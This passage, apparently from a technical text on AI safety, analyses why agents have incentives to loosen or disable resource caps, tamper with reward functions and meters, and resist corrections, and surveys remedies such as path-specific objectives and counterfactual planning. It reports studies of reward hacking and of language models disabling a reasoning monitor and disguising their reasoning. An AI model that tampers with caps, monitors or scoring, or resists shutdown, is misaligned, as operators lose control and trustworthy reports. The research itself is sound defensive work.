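In the earlier rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, two number tiles let the agent change its own rewards. The initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent steps on the user's tile, but the agent can walk around the user.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* makes the agent judge every future by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Under this objective, the agent gains nothing from the higher rewards that an altered function would pay. But an altered function would still govern the agent's later decisions, so the agent may abandon tomorrow the plan it makes today. There are two ways to handle this:

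- A *considering* agent predicts that its later decisions will follow whatever reward function is then in place. A path runs from its decision through the next reward function to its next decision, and on to results that today's function rewards. It may therefore have a reason to keep the function unchanged.
- An *ignoring* agent plans as if today's function would govern all its later decisions. No path leads from later reward functions to anything it maximises, so it has no reason to change them or protect them.

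*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives an example of an ignoring agent. Its operators can send it new reward functions through a terminal. In one step, the agent can either make ten paperclips or take over the terminal and enter a reward function that returns 10^10000. An agent that counts rewards from future reward functions takes over the terminal. Holtman's agent scores all future steps by the current reward function, so it would give up ten paperclips for no gain if it took over the terminal.

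The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent a developer gets. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will take the best available action next, even if something will override that choice. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, agents trained this way have no incentive to avoid overrides, but they also don't learn to avoid damaging themselves.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves related results for agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent that foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current goal makes only harmless changes, but it also resists its designers' corrections. The proof covers only changes to the agent itself, so a chess-playing agent that wouldn't rewrite its goal might still alter the program that reports who won.

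The other two remedies make the agent maximise a reward function that it can't affect. *Direct learning* treats the user's true reward function as a hidden fact, which the agent learns about from what the user says and does. Every path from this evidence to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions, so the agent can benefit from changing the evidence only if the change makes the evidence more informative.

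A *counterfactual reward function* is the reward function the agent would have had if it had followed a fixed *safe policy*. The diagram contains two copies of the world, one for what the agent does and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The reward function comes from the second copy, so the agent can learn more about it but can't change it. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there.

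Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do in the gridworld:

| Agent | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, maximises the reward it observes | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, considering | Avoids the user and the number tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring | Doesn't avoid the user or change the numbers itself, and collects diamonds |
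| Direct learning | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual function | Works out that the user would have corrected the function, and collects diamonds |

### Why the remedies fail for a cap

These arguments assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's decisions. In direct learning, the same assumption applies to the user's evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that the assumption can fail, for example, if others can see an agent's reward function. The agent may then want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

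A cap can't be private, because it limits resource use R through the arrows from the cap level B and the enforcement state M to R. Without those arrows, the cap would have no effect on R.

None of the agent's plans in the running example changes its objective, so *disable* still scores 10, *raise* 8 and *work* 6 if the agent judges the real future by today's objective. Direct learning gives the same scores if the operator's true objective is to get the task done. The counterfactual remedy also gives the same scores, because the agent would have had the same objective under a safe policy.

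Holtman describes a similar gap. The paperclip agent has no reason to change the terminal's signal, but the terminal is made of metal, which the agent could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent cheaper metal nearby. The equivalent for a cap would be to give the agent all the hours it can use, but then the cap would no longer limit it. Holtman also designs an agent with an enforced time limit, but removes the incentive by leaving the limit out of the agent's predictions rather than by changing its score.

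### Crediting only the first six hours

The operator can put a limit in the objective as well as in the environment. Let the *reference cap*, B*, be the number of hours from the start of the run in which work earns points. If the agent has used Q hours when it starts the task and then works on it for R hours, it scores

U = min(R, B* − Q)

With an enforced cap of six and B* = 6, the three plans score as follows:

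| Plan | Hours spent loosening the cap | Hours of task work | Task work in the first six hours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Work* | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *Raise* | 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| *Disable* | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that disables enforcement can still finish the whole task, but it earns nothing for the last six hours of work, and it does best by leaving the cap alone.

The graph still contains paths from the decision through B and M to the utility, so it still admits an incentive over both. But the agent has no such incentive here, because changing these variables doesn't change its score. If the agent chooses *work* and the cap level takes the value it would have under *raise*, the agent works for nine hours and still scores 6. If enforcement is off instead, it works for ten hours and also scores 6. Changing both together also leaves the score at 6.

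This is weaker protection than removing an arrow, because a mistake in the scoring rule can restore the incentive without changing the graph. An analyst could redraw the diagram with separate nodes for work before and after hour six, and leave out the arrows from B and M to the earlier work, but that would assume the enforced cap never falls below six hours.

The agent has a reason to loosen any enforced cap that is far enough below the reference cap. The next table keeps the enforced cap at six and varies B*:

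| Reference cap | *Work* | *Raise* | *Disable* | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | *work* |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | *work* or *raise* |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | *raise* |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | *raise* or *disable* |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 10 | *disable* |

A gap of less than an hour gives the agent no reason to act, because raising the cap takes an hour. At a reference cap of 12, the scores are the same as under the original objective.

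Setting the reference cap slightly too low is safer than setting it too high. With B* = 5, the agent scores 5 for working and gains nothing from the sixth hour, which gives the operator a margin for error. The operator also needs to know when enforcement actually stops the agent. Under the reservation scheme that Khan tested, enforcement could stop agents well below the cap on the settings page, so a reference cap copied from that page would be too high.

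The Gate reward that Lamb and colleagues tested is close to this rule because it gives credit only for success within the stated budget. On tasks that end when the agent solves them, the two are the same. Gate came within two percentage points of the best method at 39.8 per cent of budgets, while training with a cut-off did so at 20.5 per cent. Agents trained with Gate adapted to small budgets by making more tool calls per step, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. These agents had no way to change a cap, so the experiment supports using such a score in training but doesn't test whether it prevents tampering.

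### When the reference follows the current cap

The operator still has to decide where B* comes from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) illustrates the options with an envelope that contains a reward function. If the agent has to maximise the function that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect which function that is. If it has to maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can replace the function with one of its own. If it has to maximise the one that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still replace the function in the envelope, but doing so won't change its objective.

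A score that uses the cap in force at the end of the run has the same weakness as the envelope an hour from now. After *raise*, the reference cap would also be nine hours, and the agent would score 8. The simplest alternative is to use the cap at the start of the run, but then work after hour six earns nothing even if the operator grants more time, so the agent has no reason to use a legitimate extension.

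The operator could instead update the reference cap during the run whenever an authorised person changes the enforced cap. The agent would then always judge its plans by the current reference cap. This brings back the difference between considering agents and ignoring agents.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a quick method (5 points in five hours) and a thorough one (10 points in ten hours). Both caps start at six hours, and the agent knows that the operator will raise them to twelve after an hour. The agent will then switch to the thorough method and finish at hour eleven. That plan scores nothing under today's reference cap, because the agent finishes nothing in the first six hours. If the agent could instead spend the first hour locking the settings page, it would then complete the quick method at hour six and score 5.

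A considering agent therefore locks the page to stop the operator from giving it more time. An ignoring agent assumes it will stay with the quick method in any case. It expects to score 5 with or without the lock, so it has no reason to lock the page.

Ignoring later changes doesn't help when the operator wants to lower the cap. Suppose both caps start at twelve hours and the operator will cut them to six after an hour. An agent that ignores later changes still judges its work by a reference cap of twelve, but it correctly predicts that enforcement will stop it at hour six. It can use the quick method and score 5, or lock the settings page, finish the thorough method at hour eleven and score 10. The cut lowers the agent's score by stopping its work, so the privacy assumption fails again. To remove the incentive to lock the settings page, the operator has to isolate it or use an objective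 that leaves out the agent's effect on the cap.

### Learning the operator's intended cap

The number on the settings page may be a mistake. An operator might type six and mean twelve, and an agent that applies direct learning would take the intended number as its reference cap. Suppose the enforced cap is six and the agent gives probability p to an intended cap of twelve and 1 − p to an intended cap of six. Its expected scores are:

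- *Work*: 6
- *Raise*: 5 + 3p
- *Disable*: 4 + 6p

All three equal 6 when p is one third. If the agent thinks the probability that the operator meant twelve hours is above one third, it does best by disabling enforcement.

The agent also has a reason to find out what the operator meant. If p is one half, the agent averages 7 points by disabling enforcement. If it could first get a truthful answer without losing points, its average would rise to 8, because it would score 10 if the operator meant twelve hours and 6 if not. Everitt and colleagues think incentives to learn the user's aims will often be desirable, but they warn that an agent might seek this information in bad ways, such as forceful interrogation.

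Direct learning prevents an agent from biasing the evidence only if the agent interprets the evidence correctly. If the agent edited the settings page itself, it should learn nothing about the intended cap from the new number. But if its inference rule treats every number on the page as the operator's choice, it can make a twelve-hour cap look more likely by typing "12". The agent never observes the intended cap, so it can't learn the right inference rule from data alone, and the designer has to supply the rule.

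Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent with a faulty rule. On a small grid, the agent could collect money, worth 10 points if its correct career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if its correct career was medicine, and it could ask a parent which career was correct. In one version, both parents would always say medicine, but the rule kept the odds even until the agent asked, so the agent learned to avoid asking and took the money. It expected 4.9 points but scored −0.1 by the correct reward function. Similarly, an agent under a cap would avoid asking and disable enforcement if its rule kept p at one half until it asked and it could predict that the operator would say "six".

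The agent can raise its score without changing the average reference cap, so checking that average isn't enough either. Suppose half of all tasks are urgent and take five hours, while the rest take twelve. Each hour of work earns a point. The operator allows twelve hours for urgent tasks and six for the others, so the agent scores 5 and 6, an average of 5.5. If the agent can swap the labels, and both caps follow the labels, it scores 5 and 12, an average of 8.5. The average reference cap is nine hours either way. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point with a chess player that can swap the rewards for a White win and a Black win before a coin decides which side it plays. Each reward is still equally likely, but after the swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is easier than winning.

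### The cap that would have held

The counterfactual remedy sets B* to the cap that would have held under a safe policy. If the safe policy is *work*, the cap would have stayed at six hours, and the three plans again score 6, 5 and 4. This remedy also accounts for cap changes the agent didn't cause. If the operator was going to raise every project's cap to nine hours anyway, the reference cap is nine and the agent earns points for using the extra time.

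Scoring against a reference cap works less well when the actual cap changes in response to the agent. Suppose the agent sends an honest request and the operator agrees to nine hours. The reference cap stays at six because the safe policy, *work*, includes no request, so the extension doesn't raise the agent's score. The operator could add a standard request form to the safe policy, but the reference cap would then reflect only extensions that the form alone would have secured.

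Cuts to the cap are a more serious problem. If the operator sees the agent misbehave and lowers the agent's cap to four, the reference cap is still six, because the operator would have no reason to lower it under the safe policy. The agent loses two points from the cut and so has a reason to resist it.

The agent also has to predict what the operator would have done. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if the process that produces the updates is stable and works the same way under the safe policy, though the calculation may take a lot of computing power. They also suggest a fallback in which the agent learns its reward function but ignores future changes to the learning process, so it has no reason to stop the user from switching the learning off. The operator could then replace a badly inferred reference cap with a fixed number.

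### Pressure on the meter

The scoring rule credits the first six hours of work, so it needs a clock to measure them. If it uses the same meter as the enforcement mechanism, an agent that spends an hour freezing the meter, as in the earlier example, still scores 10, because all ten hours of its work appear to fall within the first six. With an accurate clock, it would score 5, less than the 6 it gets from working normally. Using the shared meter for the reference cap therefore gives the agent a new reason to tamper with the meter, because the meter now affects its score directly.

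In one case in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to write fast code and prevented the scorer from measuring the code's true running time. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao tested models in nine gridworlds. In one of them, an agent waters tomatoes but can also make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward there, but 3.4 on the hidden measure of real performance. The prompts didn't explain the task, so some of that gap may come from misunderstanding. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both measures.

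Everitt and colleagues call this problem *input tampering*, because the agent corrupts the information that its reward function receives. In their gridworld version, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. One solution is to reward the agent according to its full history of actions and observations. For instance, the agent could receive reward only if it moves up once, moves right once and then stops, which is the best way to collect the diamond. But a designer who already knew the best sequence of actions could program the agent to follow it.

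*Belief-based rewards* are more practical. Bill Hibbard proposed the idea in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The score depends on what the agent believes about the world, and observations affect it only through those beliefs. An agent that has frozen its meter knows it did so and knows that the hours are still passing. If its score counts the work it believes it did in the first six hours, freezing the meter earns it 5 points, so it does better by working normally.

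For this to work, the scoring rule has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that are both 90 per cent confident in the same thing, but one records this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule built for one would reward the opposite behaviour in the other. A considering agent may therefore have a reason to prevent updates to its predictive model, while an ignoring agent does not, provided the scoring rule is fixed and the predictive model is private.

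The agent also needs reliable evidence of how much time has passed, since its beliefs can't contain more information than its history. Many language-model agents record their progress in notes they can edit. If the scoring rule treats those notes as the agent's beliefs, the agent can falsify the notes instead of the meter.

Hibbard also proved that an agent which changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement won't rewrite its utility function to deceive itself. But *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the original utility function may directly favour self-deception, even when it depends on the state of the agent's world model.

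## Training the agent to ignore its own effects on the cap

A reference cap changes which work earns points. An operator can instead keep the original score and have the agent evaluate its plans without counting their effects through the cap. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* develops this method for any variable that an agent shouldn't use as a means to an end. The objective counts an action's effects along some causal paths and ignores those along others. Carey describes such an agent as choosing while "imagining that it cannot influence" the variable.

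### Delicate variables

The method divides the environment into ordinary variables, which the agent may influence to raise its score, and *delicate* ones. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. For a recommender, users' political views are delicate, since few designers would want to specify which views users should hold.

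A cap clearly meets the condition about harm. It also meets the condition about rewards that are hard to write, even though the operator can simply type "six hours", because *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* includes variables that designers leave out of the reward because they are someone else's responsibility, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences. The level of a cap is likewise the operator's responsibility. The paper also includes rewards that designers can't enforce, which is relevant here because an agent that can switch off a cap may also be able to switch off the penalty for doing so.

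Ignoring effects on a variable is safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. The paper compares this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. A settings page that makes users type a project's name before they delete its cap is stable in this sense because the extra step prevents accidents, but it won't stop an agent that intends to delete the cap.

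### How the objective works

In the running example, the delicate variables are the cap level B and the enforcement state M. The designer chooses a default action, here *work*, and scores each plan as follows:

1. Find the values B and M would have under the default action. The cap would be six hours and enforcement would be on.
2. Let the plan have all its other effects, including the hours it puts on the meter.
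3. Calculate the score from this combination.

| Plan | Cap level used | Enforcement used | Meter | Original score | Path-specific score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Work* | 6 | on | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| *Raise* | 6 | on | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| *Disable* | 6 | on | 2 | 10 | 4 |

*Raise* and *disable* now look like a waste of time, so the agent works.

For the general formula, write Z for the delicate variables, a for the action under evaluation, ā for the default action and π for the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Z(ā) is the value Z would have under the default. The path-specific objective is then

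U(a, π, with Z set to Z(ā)) − U(ā, π)

The second term is the same for every action, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best. With the term included, the three plans score 0, −1 and −2.

The proof that no incentive remains starts by deleting every arrow into a later delicate variable from the action or an ordinary variable. In the diagram of the cap, these are the arrows from D to B and from D to M. No path then leads from the decision to a delicate variable, so by the path criterion the altered diagram admits no instrumental control incentive over any such variable.

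The altered diagram is the relevant one for analysing the agent's incentives. Judea Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect implies that an action's effect along the remaining arrows equals its total effect in a model where every variable that depends on Z receives Z(ā), the value Z would take under action ā, in place of Z. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective is therefore an ordinary utility maximiser in that model. Incentives depend on the model in which the agent's policy is optimal, and this model contains no incentive over Z.

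The arrows from B and M to resource use stay in place, so this method doesn't need the privacy assumption that the remedies for reward tampering rely on. In the calculation, a six-hour cap still limits the agent to six hours, and only the agent's influence over the cap is left out. The paper classes several earlier remedies as special cases of this method, including current-reward-function optimisation, which holds the delicate variable at its present value.

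The agent can also use extra time that it didn't bring about. If the operator is going to raise the cap to nine hours whatever the agent does, the cap under *work* is nine and the three plans score 9, 8 and 7, so the agent works for nine hours. If the agent doesn't expect the raise, it uses the extra time once it replans from the new cap.

Cuts work differently here than under a counterfactual reference cap. Suppose the operator would lower the cap to four hours if they saw the agent misbehave. The calculation still uses six hours, the value under the default, so the agent has no reason to resist the cut. But the prospect of a cut also no longer deters it from misbehaving.

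### Setting the default

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives three ways to estimate the delicate variables under the default:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen to them under a trusted policy.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how they usually change.
- A *fixed state* holds them at their current values.

The choice matters when the operator plans to change the cap. Take the agent that can use a quick method (5 points in five hours) or a thorough one (10 points in ten hours, or nothing if unfinished). Suppose past records give the state baseline the rule that a six-hour cap doubles at hour three and a twelve-hour cap stays put. The policy baseline has an accurate model of the operator. The agent plans again after any change, and the table gives the points it actually earns:

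| What the operator does at hour three | Policy baseline | State baseline | Fixed state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raises the cap from 6 to 12 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Leaves the cap at 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cuts the cap from 12 to 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed state, the agent starts the quick method under a six-hour cap. When the operator raises the cap, nine hours are left, too few for the thorough method. If the operator is going to cut the cap instead, the agent starts the thorough method and, after the cut, doesn't have time to finish either method. The state baseline does well only when the operator follows the usual pattern. None of these errors gives the agent a reason to tamper, because its own actions never change the estimated cap.

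The policy baseline depends on a well-chosen default policy. If the operator reads a progress report before deciding whether to raise the cap, a default of doing nothing produces no report, and the estimated cap stays at six hours. The simulation also has to begin before the agent acts. If it begins after the agent has chosen *raise*, the trusted policy starts with a nine-hour cap and *raise* scores 8 again. The loan experiment in *MONA* went wrong in a similar way, because the trained model could influence the frozen model behind its approval.

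A state baseline can bring the incentive back in a less obvious way. Suppose its rule predicts a higher cap whenever the task is half finished, and progress is measured from the agent's current run. The agent could then raise the estimated cap by making the task look half finished. The paper therefore requires that the estimate not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.

### The barging and recommender experiments

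In the first of the paper's two experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points but clears the short path. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the experiment uses a fixed state.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with an 11-point penalty for barging |
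| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Neither path-specific agent received the penalty during training. The penalty measures an agent's behavior against the designer's real aims, which would be hard to write down in practice.

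In the cap's counterpart to the third row, a random action happens to disable enforcement. The agent then plans from a state without enforcement and works past hour six, even though it didn't disable enforcement to get more time. An operator who still wants the agent to stop at six hours needs a second limit or a reference cap.

The other experiment uses a simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earns a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they are shown. A population of 20 neural networks learns for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. The experiment treats preferences as delicate but loyalty as ordinary, because earning loyalty through good service is acceptable.

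The paper applied the path-specific objective to the scores that decide which networks survive. It tested all three kinds of default, with random recommendations as the policy baseline. Over 100 repetitions, all three reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed about as much as under ordinary training, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The countermeasure from Krueger and colleagues, which moves recommenders between environments, reduced drift at first but led to more drift by the end.

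The same change to selection would also work against the earlier agent that writes a persuasive report in every run to get a higher cap in the next. If developers compare agents with the cap held at six, the report writer scores 5 in every run, which is less than an agent that only works.

The simulated users' preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The users weren't stable, because anything they saw changed their preferences, so removing the incentive removed only part of the drift.

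### Planning in a world without the limit

Holtman reaches a similar result by giving the agent two models of the world. The agent acts in the *learning world* and looks for the best action in the *planning world*. Designers normally make the planning world as accurate as possible, but in *counterfactual planning* they deliberately make it wrong in a chosen respect. The agent then takes the action that is best in the planning world and carries it out in the learning world.

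Holtman's safety-interlock agent stops permanently if someone presses its stop button, if it has run for a set number of steps, or if its expected score in the planning world exceeds a threshold. The threshold is meant to catch a sudden growth in the agent's power. The planning world has none of these interlocks, so the agent there keeps running after someone presses the button. The agent therefore has no direct reason to protect itself from the button or to extend its time limit.

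One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the real interlocks reduce its real reward and remove them. Holtman answers that this treats two agents as one. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and the real system carries out that agent's choices. Greater intelligence would improve the planning agent's plans for a world without interlocks.

In the running example, all three plans score 10 in a planning world without a cap, so the agent could still choose *disable*. Subtracting 0.1 points per hour breaks the tie in favor of *work*, which takes ten hours and scores 9. *Raise* takes eleven hours and scores 8.9, and *disable* takes twelve and scores 8.8.

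An agent that plans without the limit may choose a method it doesn't have time to finish. Holding the limit at its default value avoids this problem. Under a real cap of six hours, Holtman's agent would choose the thorough method, because it could finish in its planning world, and the environment would stop it at hour six with no result. The path-specific agent, which plans with a cap of six hours, would choose the quick method and earn 5 points. Counterfactual planning is therefore better suited to an emergency stop that the operator hopes never to use than to a budget the agent should plan around.

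Removing a cap from the planning world may also take extra work. Holtman's interlocks act on the agent's choice of actions, so the agent's learned model of its environment needn't include them. But a cap that the environment enforces will show up in the agent's experience as runs that end at hour six, and the designer would have to remove that pattern from the learned model.

This approach can leave indirect incentives in place. In Holtman's example, an agent considers threatening people into helping it make paperclips. The threat works better if they can't reach the stop button, so the agent blocks the button first, even though pressing it would do nothing to the agent in the planning world. A path-specific objective could avoid this by treating people's access to the button as delicate. The modelled people would then have the same access whatever the agent did, so blocking the button wouldn't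 make the threat more effective.

### A test with language models

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tested a close relative of these objectives on agents that might resist having their goals changed. The method first gives the agent a free choice to accept or refuse each update. It then scores an action by what the action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

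score = value of the action with updates refused + δ if the agent accepts

In the calculation, the agent can refuse an update without loss, so it gains nothing by taking extra steps to block updates. The bonus makes accepting the better choice. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update.

In one gridworld, an agent had to cross two kinds of tile that sometimes triggered a shutdown, one an authorised channel and the other unauthorised. The intended behaviour was to disable the unauthorised kind and accept shutdown from the other. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this. It almost never happened with agents that were trained in the ordinary way, given bonuses for accepting updates, or forced to accept them. In a second gridworld, where the update changed which fruit the agent picked, a large bonus worked about as well as the transformation.

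Hudson then gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could submit code if it detected a plan to cheat. The figures are averages over Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo:

| Behaviour | Goal: pass the tests | Same goal, told they could disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
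| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The monitor resembles an enforcement mechanism, since it can end a run and the agent can switch it off. The fall from 73.4 to 1.0 per cent is large, but Hudson described the new goal in the prompt rather than training the models on it. Such a prompt may work much like an instruction to leave the monitor alone. Hudson expects training to produce more robust behaviour, but this hasn't been tested. The models also cheated as often as before, because the transformation changes only how an agent treats interruptions.

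For a cap, the method has the same drawback as counterfactual planning. Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. If a binding cap ends the run, the agent loses work by planning as though it could refuse, and the guarantee doesn't cover that loss.

### Estimating what would have happened

A path-specific objective evaluates the agent as if the cap responded to the default action while everything else responded to the agent's actual one. No real run combines the two, but experiments can still determine the objective's value when the effects extend over a single step. They generally can't when the effects extend over several steps. The difficulty arises when an ordinary variable influences both the later cap and the later score.

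Suppose the first hour of a task turns up a promising result half the time and a poor one otherwise, whether the agent chooses *work* or some alternative plan. After a promising result, the operator sets the cap at twelve hours and the task offers twelve hours of useful work. After a poor one, both figures are six hours. Each hour of useful work earns one point.

To score the alternative plan, the designer needs to know what cap would have followed the result from *work*, and how much useful work follows the alternative's own result. The alternative averages 9 points if the two plans always give the same kind of result, and 6 if they always give opposite kinds. The designer can't learn which is true even by running both plans thousands of times and setting the cap by hand in some runs, because no run shows both plans' results for the same task.

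A simulator can avoid the problem by replaying a task under both plans with the same random events. For recommenders, Carey points to work by Carroll and colleagues, who found assumptions under which a system can infer users' hidden preferences from gradual shifts in their behaviour. An operator who sets a cap has an easier option. They can fix the schedule of caps before the run, so nobody needs to estimate the default. Even a poor estimate removes the incentive if the agent's action can't affect the estimate, but it makes the agent's plans worse.

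### Choosing which variables to hold

The designer has to name every delicate variable. If the list contains only B and M, an agent that spends an hour freezing its meter still scores 10, because the calculation assumes a six-hour cap and working enforcement, while the meter reading stays at one hour. Adding the node for meter falsification to the list lowers that score to 5. The designer also has to account for delegating work to another agent, which earned 9 points in the earlier example. Holding the other agent's hours at zero, their value under *work*, does this.

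Listing too much causes a different problem. If the designer adds the meter reading to the list, the calculation sets it to zero for every plan. The hours spent on *raise* and *disable* then no longer lower their scores, so all three plans score 6 and the agent loses its reason to prefer *work*.

Hudson argues that designers can't list every action that would block an update, because there are too many ways to block one and an AI system may notice some that people missed. A list of variables is shorter than a list of actions, since holding the cap level fixed covers every way of changing it. But the list doesn't stop the agent from getting around the cap through a variable that nobody listed.

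### Changing the cap by accident

A path-specific agent may still change the cap as a side effect of doing something else. Suppose it can tidy its project folder without using any time and earn an extra point, but tidying deletes the file that contains the cap. The enforcement program then applies no limit. With the cap held at six in the calculation, *work* scores 6 and tidying first scores 7, so the agent tidies. Removing the cap added nothing to that score, but the next time the agent plans, it finds no cap and works until the task is finished.

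Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. An agent has one over a variable W if every optimal policy π moves W far enough from its value under a baseline policy π′:

E[distance between W under π and W under π′] > c

where c is a threshold that the analyst chooses. A diagram admits an impact incentive if directed paths lead from the decision to W and from the decision to a utility node. The two paths can be separate, so W needn't affect the score at all. A diagram of the path-specific agent contains the default cap, which affects its score, and the real cap, which doesn't. The decision still has a path to the real cap, so the diagram admits an impact incentive over it.

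A side effect isn't necessarily random or mild. The same influence can count as an incentive or a side effect depending on which part of the system the analyst models as the agent, as with the actor and critic discussed earlier. Carey points out that the influence may be just as finely tuned to the objective either way.

An *impact measure* directly penalizes side effects by subtracting points when a variable moves away from its baseline. It can compare averages over many runs, which experiments can measure, and so avoid the problem of combining two courses of events. But the penalty makes the agent's score depend on the cap, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive over it. Suppose an agent earns a point per hour and loses 2 points for every hour by which the cap differs from six. If the operator raises the cap to nine, the agent earns 9 points, loses 6 and ends with 3. If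 the agent first spends an hour locking the settings page, the cap stays at six and the agent ends with 5.

Carey recommends an impact measure when designers know what value a variable should have and want the system to defend that value against all causes of change. A path-specific objective is better when designers are worried about deliberate manipulation and can accept other changes. Most operators want to be able to change a cap themselves, which favours the path-specific objective. The settings file should then be kept where the agent won't change or delete it while tidying.

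## Checking whether real agents act on the incentive

The results so far describe optimal policies in a correct diagram. A trained agent may follow a worse policy, or it may have learned something false about its environment. It could then ignore an incentive shown in the diagram, or tamper with a cap that doesn't affect its score.

Current agents manage time and budgets so poorly that they may not act on an incentive to loosen their caps. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, notes that they keep failing even when they have timestamps. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents spent less than half of their budget for paid model calls. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An analyst can't assume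 that an agent like this will spend an hour raising its cap just because doing so would be worthwhile, so the analyst has to change the cap and see what the agent does.

### The behavioural test of intention

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention leads to a test of this kind, because it compares the agent's action with another that is guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He would still want the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

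Write π for the agent's policy, π′ for an alternative and X for the variable in question. The main condition is

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with X set to its value under π)

In the running example with a cap of six, let π be *disable*, π′ be *work* and X be the enforcement state. Both sides equal 10, so the agent intends to switch enforcement off. The test for an instrumental control incentive makes the opposite substitution, keeping *disable* but giving enforcement the value it would have under *work*.

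The full definition also uses as small a set of outcomes as possible and fixes them in as few circumstances as possible. In the earlier example, the task needs either 5 or 15 hours and the cap is 10. An agent that disables enforcement before it knows the length intends this outcome only for the long task, because the cap never stops it on the short one.

As with an instrumental control incentive, an agent can intend a variable's value only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. For intention, however, the diagram has to show what the agent believes. An agent that wrongly thinks a settings file controls its cap can edit the file intending to raise the cap, even if the file doesn't actually affect it.

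Because an operator usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. The tester fixes the outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions:

- The agent would choose an optimal policy after any such change.
- The agent prefers its policy to the alternative only when it gains strictly more from it.

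The behavioural version has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course.

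Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. It told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help, but when the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the user's question about aspirin instead. When its goal was to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints until the user said the word. It kept hinting if the user said "apple", so it did not intend the user to say "apple".

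The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have helped the model recognize what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. These demonstrations are all single exchanges, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often a model has a given intention.

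### Giving the agent the extra hours

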